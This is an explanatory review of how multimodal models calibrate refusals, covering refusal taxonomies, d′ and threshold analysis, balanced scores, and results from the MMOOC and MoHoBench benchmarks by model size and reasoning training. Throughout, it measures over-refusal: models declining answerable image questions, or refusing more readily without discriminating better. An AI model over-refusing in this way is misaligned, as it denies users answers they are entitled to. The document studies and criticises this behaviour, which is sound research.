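# How refusal calibration varies with scale and general capability in multimodal models

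## Kinds of refusal and what it means to calibrate them

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images along with text and replies in text. It should decline a request about an image if the image lacks the information needed to answer or if an answer would help someone do harm. Refusal calibration is how well a model declines such requests while still answering the rest.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a pharmacy counter. A pharmacist in a blue coat is handing a paper bag to a customer. Behind her is a single white shelf with six bottles on it, and a signed prescription lies face up on the counter. The user might send any of these requests:

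- "What colour is the pharmacist's coat?"
- "What illness does the customer have?"
- "How many bottles are on the red shelf?"
- "Use this prescription to make me a forged one."

The coat question has a plain answer. The illness question is out-of-context, meaning that a model cannot reliably answer it from the image, even with world knowledge, because a paper bag from a pharmacy fits thousands of conditions. The shelf question gets the colour wrong, but there is only one shelf, so a model can reply that it is white and holds six bottles. Questions like this, which are misleadingly framed but still answerable, are called shifted in-context questions. The reason to decline the forgery request is harm rather than missing evidence, since the photograph shows everything a forger would want to copy.

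### The stated reason for a refusal

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to image questions into four types. An *attempted answer* gives or commits to an answer, even a hedged one. An *evidence-based refusal* withholds an answer because the image does not support one. A *safety refusal* withholds an answer because the request is harmful, illegal or otherwise disallowed. A *generic refusal* withholds an answer without giving either reason.

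A model could respond to the illness question with any of the three kinds of refusal. "The photograph does not show what the customer is being treated for" is evidence-based, "I cannot disclose private medical information" is a safety refusal, and "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is generic. A fourth reply, "I can't tell from the photograph, but it is probably diabetes", starts as a refusal but then gives an answer. The taxonomy has a separate flag for such mixed responses, which a judge can add to any of the four labels.

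Counting refusals alone would give the privacy reply as much credit as the evidence-based one. Yet a model that declined for privacy may not have detected that the evidence was missing. If asked what the customer ate for breakfast, which is just as unanswerable but much less sensitive, it may well invent an answer. Generic refusals leave the same doubt, and they are common. Of the 125 refusals that Suresh and colleagues recorded from InternVL3-2B, a small open model from 2025, 48 gave no clear reason.

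The labels describe a model's response, but an evaluator has to judge separately, based on the request, whether a refusal was warranted. Suresh and colleagues count an unsupported premise among the grounds for an evidence-based refusal. A model that declined the shelf question because the photograph contains no red shelf would therefore receive that label, although it could have corrected the colour and counted the bottles.

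*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes policy-based refusals from refusals over unreliable information, for text-only models that answer from supplied documents. It also tests whether a model identifies the right defect in the documents, such as a contradiction or a missing fact. On the single-document test, GPT-4o, since replaced by newer models, identified the right defect in only 54.1% of its refusals.

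Labelling thousands of responses by hand is slow, so most researchers use a judge model, which is a language model that takes the request, the response and the label definitions and returns a label or a score. Judges do fairly well when they only have to decide whether a response is a refusal. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had both people and the language model DeepSeek-V3 count refusals by four open vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, and the two refusal rates differed by at most 6.5 percentage points. A gap of that size is small relative to a refusal rate of 90%, but in one condition the human count was 2.0% and the judge's was 8.0%. Similar totals can also hide disagreement over individual responses.

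Finer judgements are less reliable. Muhamed and colleagues had four language models vet one another's test questions and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.19 on the single-document test. On the multi-document test, Amazon's Nova-Pro passed 98.5% of the questions it had written, while the other models passed 55.5% of them. Vetting questions is a different task from labelling refusals, so these figures do not carry over directly, but they are a reason to want human checks on any judge that sorts refusals by reason. Suresh and colleagues used Qwen3.5 as their judge and report no human checks of its labels.

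### Two errors, and two meanings of calibration

A model can make two kinds of refusal error. In a *missed refusal*, the model answers or complies when it should have declined, such as by naming an illness for the customer or drafting the forgery. In an *over-refusal*, the model declines a request it could properly have answered, such as the coat question or the shelf question.

Missed refusals and over-refusals are measured on different sets of requests. The refusal rate (RR) is the share of cases calling for refusal that the model declines, so the missed-refusal rate is 1 − RR. The over-refusal rate (ORR), which Muhamed and colleagues call the false refusal rate, is the share of properly answerable requests that the model declines. A single refusal rate across both sets is not very informative, because it rises with the share of unanswerable questions as well as with the model's tendency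 to refuse.

"Calibration" has an older meaning in machine learning, which concerns stated confidence. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if, of all the things she calls 70% likely, about 70% turn out true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's responses into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of responses:

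ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of responses in bin b, N is the total number of responses, acc_b is the accuracy in the bin and conf_b is its confidence. Muhamed and colleagues asked models to attach one of five confidence levels to every response and used the midpoint of each level as conf_b. At the top level, which has a midpoint of 95%, two 2025 models, Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-4.1, were right 68.5% and 40.6% of the time, respectively. The models tested gave that level to between 73% and 99% of their responses.

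A model can be perfectly calibrated in one sense and fail in the other. A model that answers every illness question with a guess, adds "I am 5% sure", and is right one time in twenty has an ECE of zero on those questions, but it has missed every refusal. Another model might overstate its confidence by 20 points on everything, yet always be less confident on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Its ECE is poor, but a developer could pick a cut-off that separates the two sets without error. Refusal depends on how a model ranks cases and where the cut-off falls, not on whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

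### Discrimination and threshold

Signal-detection theory separates two quantities, ranking and cutting. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s to describe how an observer tells a faint signal from noise, such as a radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft. An operator who reports more aircraft may be better at telling them from noise, or may just be more willing to report a blip as an aircraft.

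The theory, applied to refusal, assumes that every request produces in the model some amount of evidence that the request calls for refusal. These amounts form a bell curve for answerable questions and a second bell curve, with the same width but a higher centre, for unanswerable ones. The curves overlap because some answerable questions produce more evidence for refusal than some unanswerable ones. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures *discrimination*, or how well the model separates cases that call for refusal from cases that do not. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the *refusal threshold*, so a model with a low threshold refuses readily.

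Both quantities follow from the two rates. With z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it,

d′ = z(RR) − z(ORR)

In an invented example, model A refuses 90% of unanswerable questions and 40% of answerable ones, while model B refuses 70% and 5%. B separates the two sets better, with a d′ of 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17, against 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.53, for A. A refuses more because its threshold is lower, at 0.25 standard deviations above the centre of the answerable curve, against 1.64 for B. A would therefore look clearly better on a test made only of unanswerable questions, even though it separates the two sets less well.

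If B's developer lowered its threshold until B also refused 90% of unanswerable questions, B would refuse about 19% of answerable ones, compared with A's 40%. If A's developer raised its threshold until A refused only 5% of answerable questions, A would refuse only about 46% of unanswerable ones, compared with B's 70%.

The practical importance of this depends on the mix of requests and on how harmful each kind of error is. Among 1,000 questions of which 100 are unanswerable, A fails to refuse 10 unanswerable questions and wrongly declines 360 answerable ones, while B fails to refuse 30 and wrongly declines 45. At their current thresholds, A is the better choice only if a missed refusal is at least about 16 times as harmful as an over-refusal. That could be true for a model reading medical scans, but even there B would do better than A if its threshold for refusing were lowered.

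Real models show the same pattern, though less neatly. On the single-document test of Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o wrongly refused 62.8% of answerable questions and missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made. OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly refused 17.8% and missed 21.5%. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for o4-mini, so they differ mostly in threshold. (Elsewhere the paper reports that GPT-4o refused 88.4% of the unanswerable questions, which is hard to reconcile with missing only 4.3% and would lower its d′ to about 0.9.) Across the models on that test, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, meaning that models that missed fewer refusals tended to over-refuse more. Models that differed mainly in threshold would show this pattern.

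The theory assumes two bell curves of equal width. One pair of rates per model cannot test that assumption, so an evaluator would need several pairs from the same model at different thresholds. The formula also gives no finite d′ when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Finally, d′ depends on the questions as well as the model. Over-refusal was so high in the test above because Muhamed and colleagues had altered the answerable questions to look doubtful. With easy questions instead, ORR would fall towards zero and d′ would rise without any change in the model.

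Evidence-based and safety refusal should also be treated separately, because judging whether a fact is visible and judging whether a request is for forgery are different skills. A model could have a high d′ for one and a low d′ for the other.

### A single score for both errors

Researchers who want one number often combine the two rates. Yang and colleagues use a score that they credit to Simhi and colleagues' *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of autonomous language models. It is the harmonic mean of the refusal rate where refusal is due and the acceptance rate where it is not:

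balanced score = 2 · RR · (1 − ORR) / (RR + 1 − ORR)

For A this gives 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / 1.50 = 0.72, and for B 2 × 0.70 × 0.95 / 1.65 ≈ 0.81. A model that refuses everything has an RR of 1 and an ORR of 1, so the numerator and the score are both zero. A model that answers everything also scores zero.

| Invented model | RR | ORR | d′ | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | 0.72 |
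| B | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.81 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | undefined | 0 |
| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why the formula has to include the second rate. They trained a small add-on that shifts a vision-language model's internal activations towards refusal whenever a question falls under a topic the operator has excluded. This is refusal by topic, so the image may contain all the evidence needed to answer. They tested the add-on with and without a component meant to protect permitted questions. The model refused 95% of excluded questions in both cases, but it refused 97% of permitted questions without the component and only 0.5% with it. The balanced scores are about 0.06 without the component and 0.97 with it.

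The balanced score still depends on both discrimination and threshold. The random refuser in the table scores 0.50 with no discrimination. Model A's score could rise from 0.72 to about 0.78, with d′ fixed at 1.53, if its developer raised the threshold until the two error rates were equal. A higher balanced score therefore doesn't prove that a model has become better at telling the cases apart. Showing that requires both error rates.

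### Scale, general capability and post-training

*Scale* here means parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in the network. It is distinct from capability, although larger models are often more capable. Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word fragment or a patch of an image) through only a few of their many sub-networks. Such a model might have 200 billion parameters in total and use 20 billion for any one token. The total count affects how much the model can store, while the active count affects how much computation it spends per token. It is not obvious which count to use when comparing it with an ordinary 20-billion-parameter model.

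Training compute is a separate measure of scale. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six arithmetic operations per active parameter per training token. By that rule, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens used more compute (about 7.2 × 10²³ operations) than one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (about 5.9 × 10²³). Developers of closed models commonly publish neither parameter counts nor token counts.

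*General capability* means performance on broad multimodal benchmarks such as MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images, or MMStar, whose questions are meant to be unanswerable without the image. A model can improve on these without more parameters, through better data, a better image encoder, or reasoning training, in which developers reward the model for reaching correct answers after long written working. Every question on these benchmarks has a correct answer, and a model that declines to answer gets no credit. A rising score could therefore come with both better perception, which should help discrimination, and a stronger tendency to answer, which would raise the refusal threshold.

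Post-training makes it harder to tell how scale affects refusal. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of data, with images included at some stage, and developers then train it further to shape how it responds. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example requests with the responses they want. In preference optimization, they give it pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one marked, and adjust the weights to make the better one more likely. Much of a model's refusal behaviour comes from post-training, and it can change while scale and benchmark scores barely change. Suresh and colleagues raised some models' refusal rates by more than 50 points through post-training with no detectable change in MMMU accuracy. So when a large model from one company refuses better than a small model from another, the difference may have nothing to do with size. Models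 of different sizes within one family are easier to compare, provided the developer gave them all the same post-training.

Greater scale or capability could improve discrimination, so that missed refusals fall with no rise in over-refusal; move the threshold, so that one error falls and the other grows; or do neither. Suppose a larger sibling of model B refuses 85% of unanswerable questions where B refuses 70%. If its over-refusal rate is still 5%, d′ has risen from 2.17 to about 2.68, and the larger model is better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions. If over-refusal has risen from 5% to 13%, d′ is almost unchanged, and the larger model only refuses more readily. A benchmark made up entirely of unanswerable questions cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only the 85%. Suresh and colleagues ran their experiments on such a benchmark, MoHoBench, and list the lack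 of matched answerable questions as a limitation.

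## Out-of-context questions and answerable questions that resemble them

*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) adds the answerable questions that MoHoBench lacks. The benchmark contains more than 41,000 image-question pairs, some with out-of-context questions and the rest with shifted in-context questions. A model that declines every question that seems odd will do well on the out-of-context questions and badly on the others.

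They tested 18 models. Thirteen are open, ranging from LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) to Google's Gemma 4 (2026). The five closed ones are OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by then, and two of these, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, served as judges.

### Eight categories of question

Zhu and colleagues first ask whether the image, together with general world knowledge, supports a reliable answer. Questions without that support go into one of five out-of-context categories, four of which they credit to MoHoBench, and the rest go into one of three shifted categories. They classify a question with several defects by its main defect.

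| Category | Source of the difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Out-of-context** | | |
| Multimodal ambiguity | The image is unclear or the question is vague | What a sign says, when it is too blurred to read |
| Visual false premise | The question is about something that is not there | The colour of a man's hat, when he has no hat |
| Uncertain spatial and physical context | Depth, hidden parts or physical forces are unclear | Which way blocks will fall, when their support is unclear |
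| Unclear logic and symbols | Symbols are illegible or clues are too few | The next figure in a puzzle that gives too few examples |
| Missing knowledge and background | The answer depends on facts about this particular case | What a gesture means, when the culture is unknown |
| **Shifted in-context** | | |
| Misleading premise | A false or irrelevant claim accompanies an answerable question | The object at the centre of "this Picasso painting", when the image is a photograph |
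| Partial answerability | The image supports only some parts of the question | What a person is doing and what the weather is like, when only the person is visible |
| Image-question mismatch | The question describes the wrong scene | What is on the table "at this formal dinner", when the image shows a beach |

The hat question and the Picasso question both contain a falsehood, but a model should answer only the Picasso question. Removing the mention of Picasso leaves a question about what is at the centre of the image, which a model can answer by looking, whereas removing the hat leaves nothing to answer. By this test, the question about the red shelf in the pharmacy photograph is also answerable, because removing the word "red" leaves a question about how many bottles are on the shelf.

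The border is not always so clear. The instructions for writing false-premise questions also cover objects that exist but lack an attribute the question gives them, and the red shelf fits that description. A question writer could have given the question either label. The reply "the shelf is white, and it holds six bottles" would be correct under one label but might count as a missed refusal under the other.

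All eight categories come in three formats: yes/no, multiple choice with four options, and open-ended.

### Building and checking the questions

Three models (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GPT-4o and o1) wrote most of the text for newly collected images: a caption, a question, and an explanation of why the question does or does not have an answer. People wrote additional questions. Zhu and colleagues also took questions from three older benchmarks, MME, MMStar and OK-VQA, and paired them with the wrong images.

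GPT-4o, o1 and o3 then judged separately whether each generated question was answerable, and only questions on which all three agreed were kept. For each remaining question, annotators checked the answerability judgement, reference answer, explanation and category, and whether the question read naturally. They corrected small errors and discarded invalid questions, and an additional annotator settled disagreements.

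The unanimity rule probably makes the benchmark easier than real use, since it removes the borderline questions on which a model's judgement matters most. It may also favour some of the tested models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all filtered the questions before being tested on them, and two of the three had also written questions, as had Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The filtering was therefore likely to remove a question that confused o1, but could easily keep one that confused Gemma 4.

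MMOOC's questions repeat their wording less than MoHoBench's. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a collection of texts repeats its own wording, is 2.0 for MMOOC and 36.8 for MoHoBench. Less repetition makes it harder for a model to spot unanswerable questions by phrasing alone, although several models still declined many of them when given no image.

### How the scoring works

For out-of-context questions, the judges decide whether each response is a correct refusal. They also give it a refusal-rationality score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for recognizing what information is missing and explaining this from the image. The headline score is the average of the two:

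out-of-context score = (refusal rate + refusal rationality) / 2

For shifted questions, accuracy takes the place of the refusal rate, and the judges score whether the answer is correct and consistent with the image:

shifted in-context score = (accuracy + answer rationality) / 2

The out-of-context score is therefore not a refusal rate, and the two can differ widely. On yes/no questions with a false premise, Qwen3.5-27B declined 44% of the time but received 82.5 for rationality, for a score of 63.25. Refusals could have contributed at most 44 of those 82.5 points, so at least 38.5 must have come from responses that noticed the problem but didn't count as refusals. For example, a model asked "Is the pharmacist's dog brown?" might reply "No, there is no dog in the photograph", which is accurate and helpful but commits to an answer.

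Accuracy on the answerable questions does not separate over-refusal from plain error, because declining to say what is on the table and naming the wrong object are both marked wrong. So 1 minus accuracy is only an upper limit on the over-refusal rate, and these results are not enough to calculate d′. A model that always guesses also gets about 50% accuracy on answerable yes/no questions but a refusal rate of zero on unanswerable ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 53% accuracy on the answerable yes/no questions, barely above chance. Most models score much higher on shifted questions than on out-of-context ones, but part of that gap comes from the scoring.

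The judges were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none of which wrote, filtered or answered any questions. Zhu and colleagues averaged the judges' rationality scores and compared the results with human ratings on a random sample of 2,000 responses. People and judges agreed 96.8% of the time on refusals and 89.3% on rationality. This is a better check than most studies of refusal have. The higher agreement on refusals suggests that the refusal rate is the safer measure when the two halves of the score disagree.

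### How many questions stand behind each score

Zhu and colleagues do not state how many questions they put to each model, but their results suggest about 50 for each combination of model, category and format. Of the 270 refusal rates they report for the five out-of-context categories, 267 are even whole percentages. With 50 questions, each question is worth 2 percentage points, so every rate would be even. With 100 questions, about half of the rates should have been odd.

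The rationality scores support the same conclusion. Nearly all are multiples of half a point, the step that quarter marks produce over 50 questions. Averaging three judges should produce finer steps, so there may have been some rounding. Two of the three odd refusal rates, 27% and 63%, belong to o3 and would fit a cell of 100 questions. The third, 49.25% for Ministral-3-14B, looks like an error in which three numbers changed places, and the correct rate was probably 46%.

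If this inference is right, each model was tested on roughly 1,200 of the 41,000 questions, not counting those with shuffled images. A refusal rate of 50% in a single cell would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so many of the differences between individual cells could be due to chance. Averaging over the five out-of-context categories gives 250 questions and a margin of about 6 points, or about 9 for the difference between two models. The 9-point margin assumes that the two models' results are independent, and it could be somewhat smaller if both were tested on the same questions.

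### Scores by category and format

The table below averages each model's scores over the five out-of-context categories and over the three shifted ones, with equal weight for each category.

| Model | Out-of-context: yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Shifted: yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 13 | 32 | 20 | 76 | 74 | 61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34 | 41 | 51 | 79 | 83 | 76 |
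| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38 | 44 | 31 | 82 | 88 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39 | 36 | 47 | 81 | 91 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 37 | 48 | 78 | 91 | 83 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 3 | 8 | 56 | 34 | 31 |
| InternVL3-2B | 22 | 8 | 23 | 67 | 68 | 56 |
| InternVL3-8B | 41 | 24 | 24 | 67 | 70 | 62 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 52 | 60 | 69 | 78 | 86 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | 53 | 64 | 74 | 87 | 76 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 34 | 34 | 48 | 74 | 86 | 72 |
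| Ministral-3-8B | 45 | 40 | 48 | 72 | 81 | 74 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 47 | 47 | 38 | 76 | 80 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 42 | 47 | 78 | 76 | 73 |
| o1 | 61 | 42 | 52 | 77 | 79 | 71 |
| o3 | 32 | 27 | 42 | 73 | 76 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 14 | 12 | 64 | 65 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 13 | 27 | 81 | 48 | 30 |

No model scores close to full marks on the out-of-context questions. The highest score is 69, by Gemma-4-26B on open-ended questions. o1 has the highest score on yes/no questions, 61, but declined only 54% of them.

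Averaged over all 18 models, the three formats look about equally hard, with out-of-context scores of 36, 33 and 39. But the hardest categories differ by format. Spatial and physical questions average 21 in yes/no form, 53 in multiple choice and 22 when open-ended. False-premise questions show the reverse pattern, averaging 50, 23 and 54. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a list of options helps models detect spatial uncertainty. A list may have the opposite effect on false-premise questions, since offering four possible colours for a hat that isn't there could lead a model to pick one. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

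Among the shifted questions, open-ended ones with several parts were the hardest, with an average score of 51. To do well, a model has to answer the part the image supports without inventing the rest or refusing the whole question. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 1% of these right, and the best model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, got 68%.

### Larger and smaller models in the same family

Five of the model families appear in more than one size. The longest series is Qwen3-VL, with three models that Alibaba released in 2025. Their out-of-context scores on yes/no questions rise with size, from 13 for the 2B model to 34 for the 8B and 38 for the 30B. Their scores on multiple-choice questions also rise, from 32 to 41 to 44. On open-ended questions, the 8B model scores highest at 51, compared with 20 for the 2B and 31 for the 30B.

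The refusal rates alone show the same orderings. On open-ended questions, the three models declined 19%, 47% (8B) and 28% (30B) respectively. The 8B's 19-point lead over the 30B is about twice the estimated margin, and the 8B was ahead in all five categories. On yes/no questions, the rates were 8%, 23% and 28%, and the 30B's 5-point lead over the 8B could easily be chance.

A lower refusal threshold alone would not explain the 8B's lead. A model that only refused more readily should have done worse on the answerable questions, but the 8B got 79% of the open-ended answerable questions right, against 68% for the 30B. The 30B is not a weaker model in general either. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the versions that answer without long written reasoning score 69.6 (8B) and 74.2 (30B) on MMMU, and 70.9 and 72.1 on MMStar.

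The order of the models by size depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. The only 30B model that Qwen Team describe is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives more exact counts of 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters for the base version of the text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. By active parameters, the "30B" is between the 2B and the 8B.

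On open-ended questions, the scores of 20, 31 and 51 rise with the number of active parameters. But on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the model with 3 billion active parameters scores slightly above the one with 8 billion. Scores in those two formats follow the total parameter count, which doesn't fit the open-ended results.

The models in the family also differ in more than size. Qwen Team gave the 2B and 4B models an image encoder with about 300 million parameters, compared with about 400 million in the larger models. They also trained their lightweight models on the outputs of stronger ones. Some of the improvement from 2B to 8B could therefore come from the larger image encoder, and differences in post-training could affect any of the comparisons.

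The ordering changes again with the source of the questions. On open-ended OK-VQA questions that Zhu and colleagues had paired with the wrong images, the refusal rates of the three Qwen3-VL models rose from 60% to 79% to 83%. A question about a surfer is easy to reject when the photograph shows a kitchen. The other open-ended questions were written by models or people looking at the actual image, so their defects are subtler. On shuffled yes/no questions from MME, the same three models declined only 1%, 2% and 4%. This may be less of a failure than it seems, because "no" can be a correct answer to a question about whether something is present, even with the wrong image.

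The other families give mixed results:

- **InternVL3, 2B to 8B.** The score rises from 22 to 41 on yes/no questions and from 8 to 24 on multiple choice, but barely moves on open-ended ones (23 and 24). The open-ended refusal rates are 22% and 21%.
- **Ministral-3, 8B to 14B.** The larger model is 2 points ahead on yes/no and 7 ahead on multiple choice. On open-ended questions it is 10 behind, and it also does worse on the answerable ones, with 65 against 74.
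- **Gemma 4, 26B to 31B.** The 26B is level on yes/no, 7 points ahead on multiple choice and 5 ahead on open-ended questions. The refusal rates differ by at most 6 points in any format, which is within the estimated margin.
- **Qwen3.5, 27B to 122B.** The two are within about 2 points of each other in every format.

As with Qwen3-VL, the relative sizes of the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models depend on whether one counts total or active parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 26B model activates 3.8 billion parameters per token, while the 31B model is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. The 26B model declines out-of-context questions about as well as the 31B model with about an eighth of the active parameters. The "A10B" in the largest Qwen3.5 model's name indicates about 10 billion active parameters, which is fewer than the smaller 27B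 model uses if that model is dense, as its name implies. The two Qwen3.5 models could perform about equally because size makes no difference, or because the effects of the larger model's higher total and lower active count offset each other.

The clearest gains therefore come between 2B and 8B, though InternVL3 shows none in that range on open-ended questions. Above 8B, no family improves consistently across formats. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that larger models often do better, but not reliably. These results are weak evidence about scale in general, because only one family has three sizes and the largest increases in size involve mixture-of-experts models.

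Differences between developers are larger than most of the differences within a family. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters in total, more than ten times as many as either Gemma 4 model, yet Gemma-4-26B beats it by 17 points on yes/no questions, 27 on multiple choice and 20 on open-ended ones. One possible reason is post-training. Google DeepMind included data that encouraged hedging and refusals to reduce invented answers, and reports that this improved factuality without harming other results, but it does not isolate the effect on questions about images. The Gemma models' lead does not seem to come from widespread over-refusal, because their scores on answerable questions are close to those of Llama 4 Maverick.

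### The closed models

Among the closed models, o1 has the highest out-of-context score in every format, although it leads GPT-4o by less than a point on multiple choice. Both Gemma 4 models beat o1 on multiple choice and open-ended questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores between 12 and 17, below every open model except LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3-2B on multiple choice, and Qwen3-VL-2B on yes/no questions. Claude Opus 4.6 does reasonably well on yes/no questions, scoring 36, but scores only 13 on multiple choice and 27 on open-ended questions.

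Zhu and colleagues take these results as a sign that stronger general reasoning does not necessarily bring stable refusal. Although Gemini and Claude both did badly on answerable questions too, their weak scores seem to support this. On the open-ended answerable questions, Gemini scored 45 and Claude 30, while the 2B version of Qwen3-VL scored 61. Claude scored just below LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023.

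A shifted refusal threshold alone cannot produce this pattern, because it makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. Claude declined only 24% of the open-ended out-of-context questions and got only 27% of the answerable ones right. Unless it declined answerable questions more often than out-of-context ones, at least 49% of its responses to the answerable questions were wrong or unusable rather than refusals.

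It is hard to believe that Claude Opus 4.6 gets half of such questions wrong. When Qwen Team tested the older Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMStar, both scored above 70, and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 58.3 without writing out long reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 also scores 81 on MMOOC's answerable yes/no questions, one of the highest scores, so it can evidently see the images. The errors seem to arise when the response has to be longer than a yes or a no, or when someone has to extract an answer from it.

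Gemini's rationality scores are also oddly low relative to its refusal rates. It declined 17% of open-ended out-of-context questions but received only 7 points for rationality, and on multiple choice it declined 20% and received 8 points. Every other model's rationality score is higher than its refusal rate in both formats. Gemini's refusals therefore earned less than half of the credit available for their reasons. Empty or truncated responses could have this effect if the judges counted some of them as refusals but found no explanation to reward. Such responses could occur if hidden reasoning used up the output limit, or if the test software recorded a failed request as a blank.

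Other results count against a general fault. On the questions with shuffled images, Gemini declined 73% of the MMStar questions and 82% of the OK-VQA ones, and Claude declined 66% and 70%, in line with most of the other models. Whatever lowered their scores elsewhere did not affect every run in the same way. Refusals without a stated reason would also explain Gemini's low rationality scores, but not its wrong answers on answerable questions. A fault in collecting or processing the outputs remains possible but unproven, and only the raw responses could settle it. Until those are checked, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those of Claude Opus 4.6 outside the yes/no format, are poor evidence about how either model handles missing evidence.

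The argument about reasoning does not depend on those two models. OpenAI trained o1 and o3, but not GPT-4o, to work through problems at length before answering. All three have ordinary scores on answerable questions, between 67 and 79. On out-of-context yes/no questions, o1 scores 61, GPT-4o 44 and o3 32. GPT-4o also beats o3 in the other two formats, by 15 and 5 points. o3 is the newer and generally stronger of the two reasoning models, so it should not have come last if reasoning training reliably improved refusal.

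The result for o3 is more surprising because o3 helped filter the questions. A generated question stayed in the benchmark only if o3, GPT-4o and o1 agreed on whether it was answerable. Yet when o3 was asked the benchmark's questions as ordinary yes/no questions, it declined only 25% of the out-of-context ones. Some of the test questions may have been handwritten and never assessed by o3, and annotators may have changed some labels. Even so, o3 probably answered many questions that it had earlier classed as unanswerable, so asking a model whether a question can be answered seems to get a different result from asking the question itself.

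The results for these three models support Zhu and colleagues' claim that strong reasoning does not guarantee stable refusal. They do not show that reasoning makes refusal worse, since o1 does better than GPT-4o on yes/no questions and about as well or better in the other formats. All three are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and they differ in much more than the amount of reasoning.

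## Does a larger model refuse better?

The MMOOC results come from small samples, and only one of the model families has three sizes. Other researchers have compared more models or more sizes within a family.

### Reasons to expect an effect

A model has to conclude that a man has no hat before it can decline a question about the hat's colour. If the model often overlooks hats, not seeing one is weak evidence that there isn't one. A larger model usually sees more detail, so it should have better grounds for concluding that something is absent. It should also over-refuse less, since it can read small print or count half-hidden bottles when a smaller model can't.

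Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, found some support for this link between perception and refusal. They asked five open models 1,000 unanswerable questions about images, then added random noise to the images and asked again. Refusal rates mostly fell. Lowering the contrast, which darkens an image and hides detail, had mixed effects, and some models refused noticeably more. Zhu, Duan and colleagues suggest that a noisy image leaves enough visible for a model to answer as if it understood the scene.

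The opposite expectation starts from language. A larger model is better at predicting which answers usually go with a question, so it can produce something plausible even when the image is no help. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does little to discourage this. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. For a question Q, an image V and an answer A, the difference in training loss is

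loss(ignoring the image) − loss(using it) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given the image as well, and I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image adds. The more predictable the answers are without the image, the less ignoring it increases a model's loss. Suppose that 90% of the pharmacists in the training photographs wear white coats and 10% wear blue ones. On questions about coat colour, a model that ignores the image and always gives white a probability of 90% has an average loss of about 0.47 bits, while a model that reads the colour perfectly has a loss of zero. If the two colours were equally common, ignoring the image would result in an average loss of one bit.

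Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalizes a model for answering them. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models on blank and mismatched images, and the models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of cases. But the argument applies to models of any size. A larger model can learn both to predict typical answers and to read images more accurately, and the formula doesn't determine which improvement matters more when the evidence is missing.

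### MoHoBench's comparison of 28 models

MoHoBench contains 12,158 questions, all meant to be unanswerable, about 2,334 images. The questions fall into four categories, shown here with invented examples for the pharmacy photograph.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | 3,122 | Why did the customer come today and not last week? |
| False premise | 2,623 | How does the pharmacist keep the snow off the counter? |
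| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Does the scene express the loneliness of illness? |
| Vague description | 2,430 | What is that one made of? |

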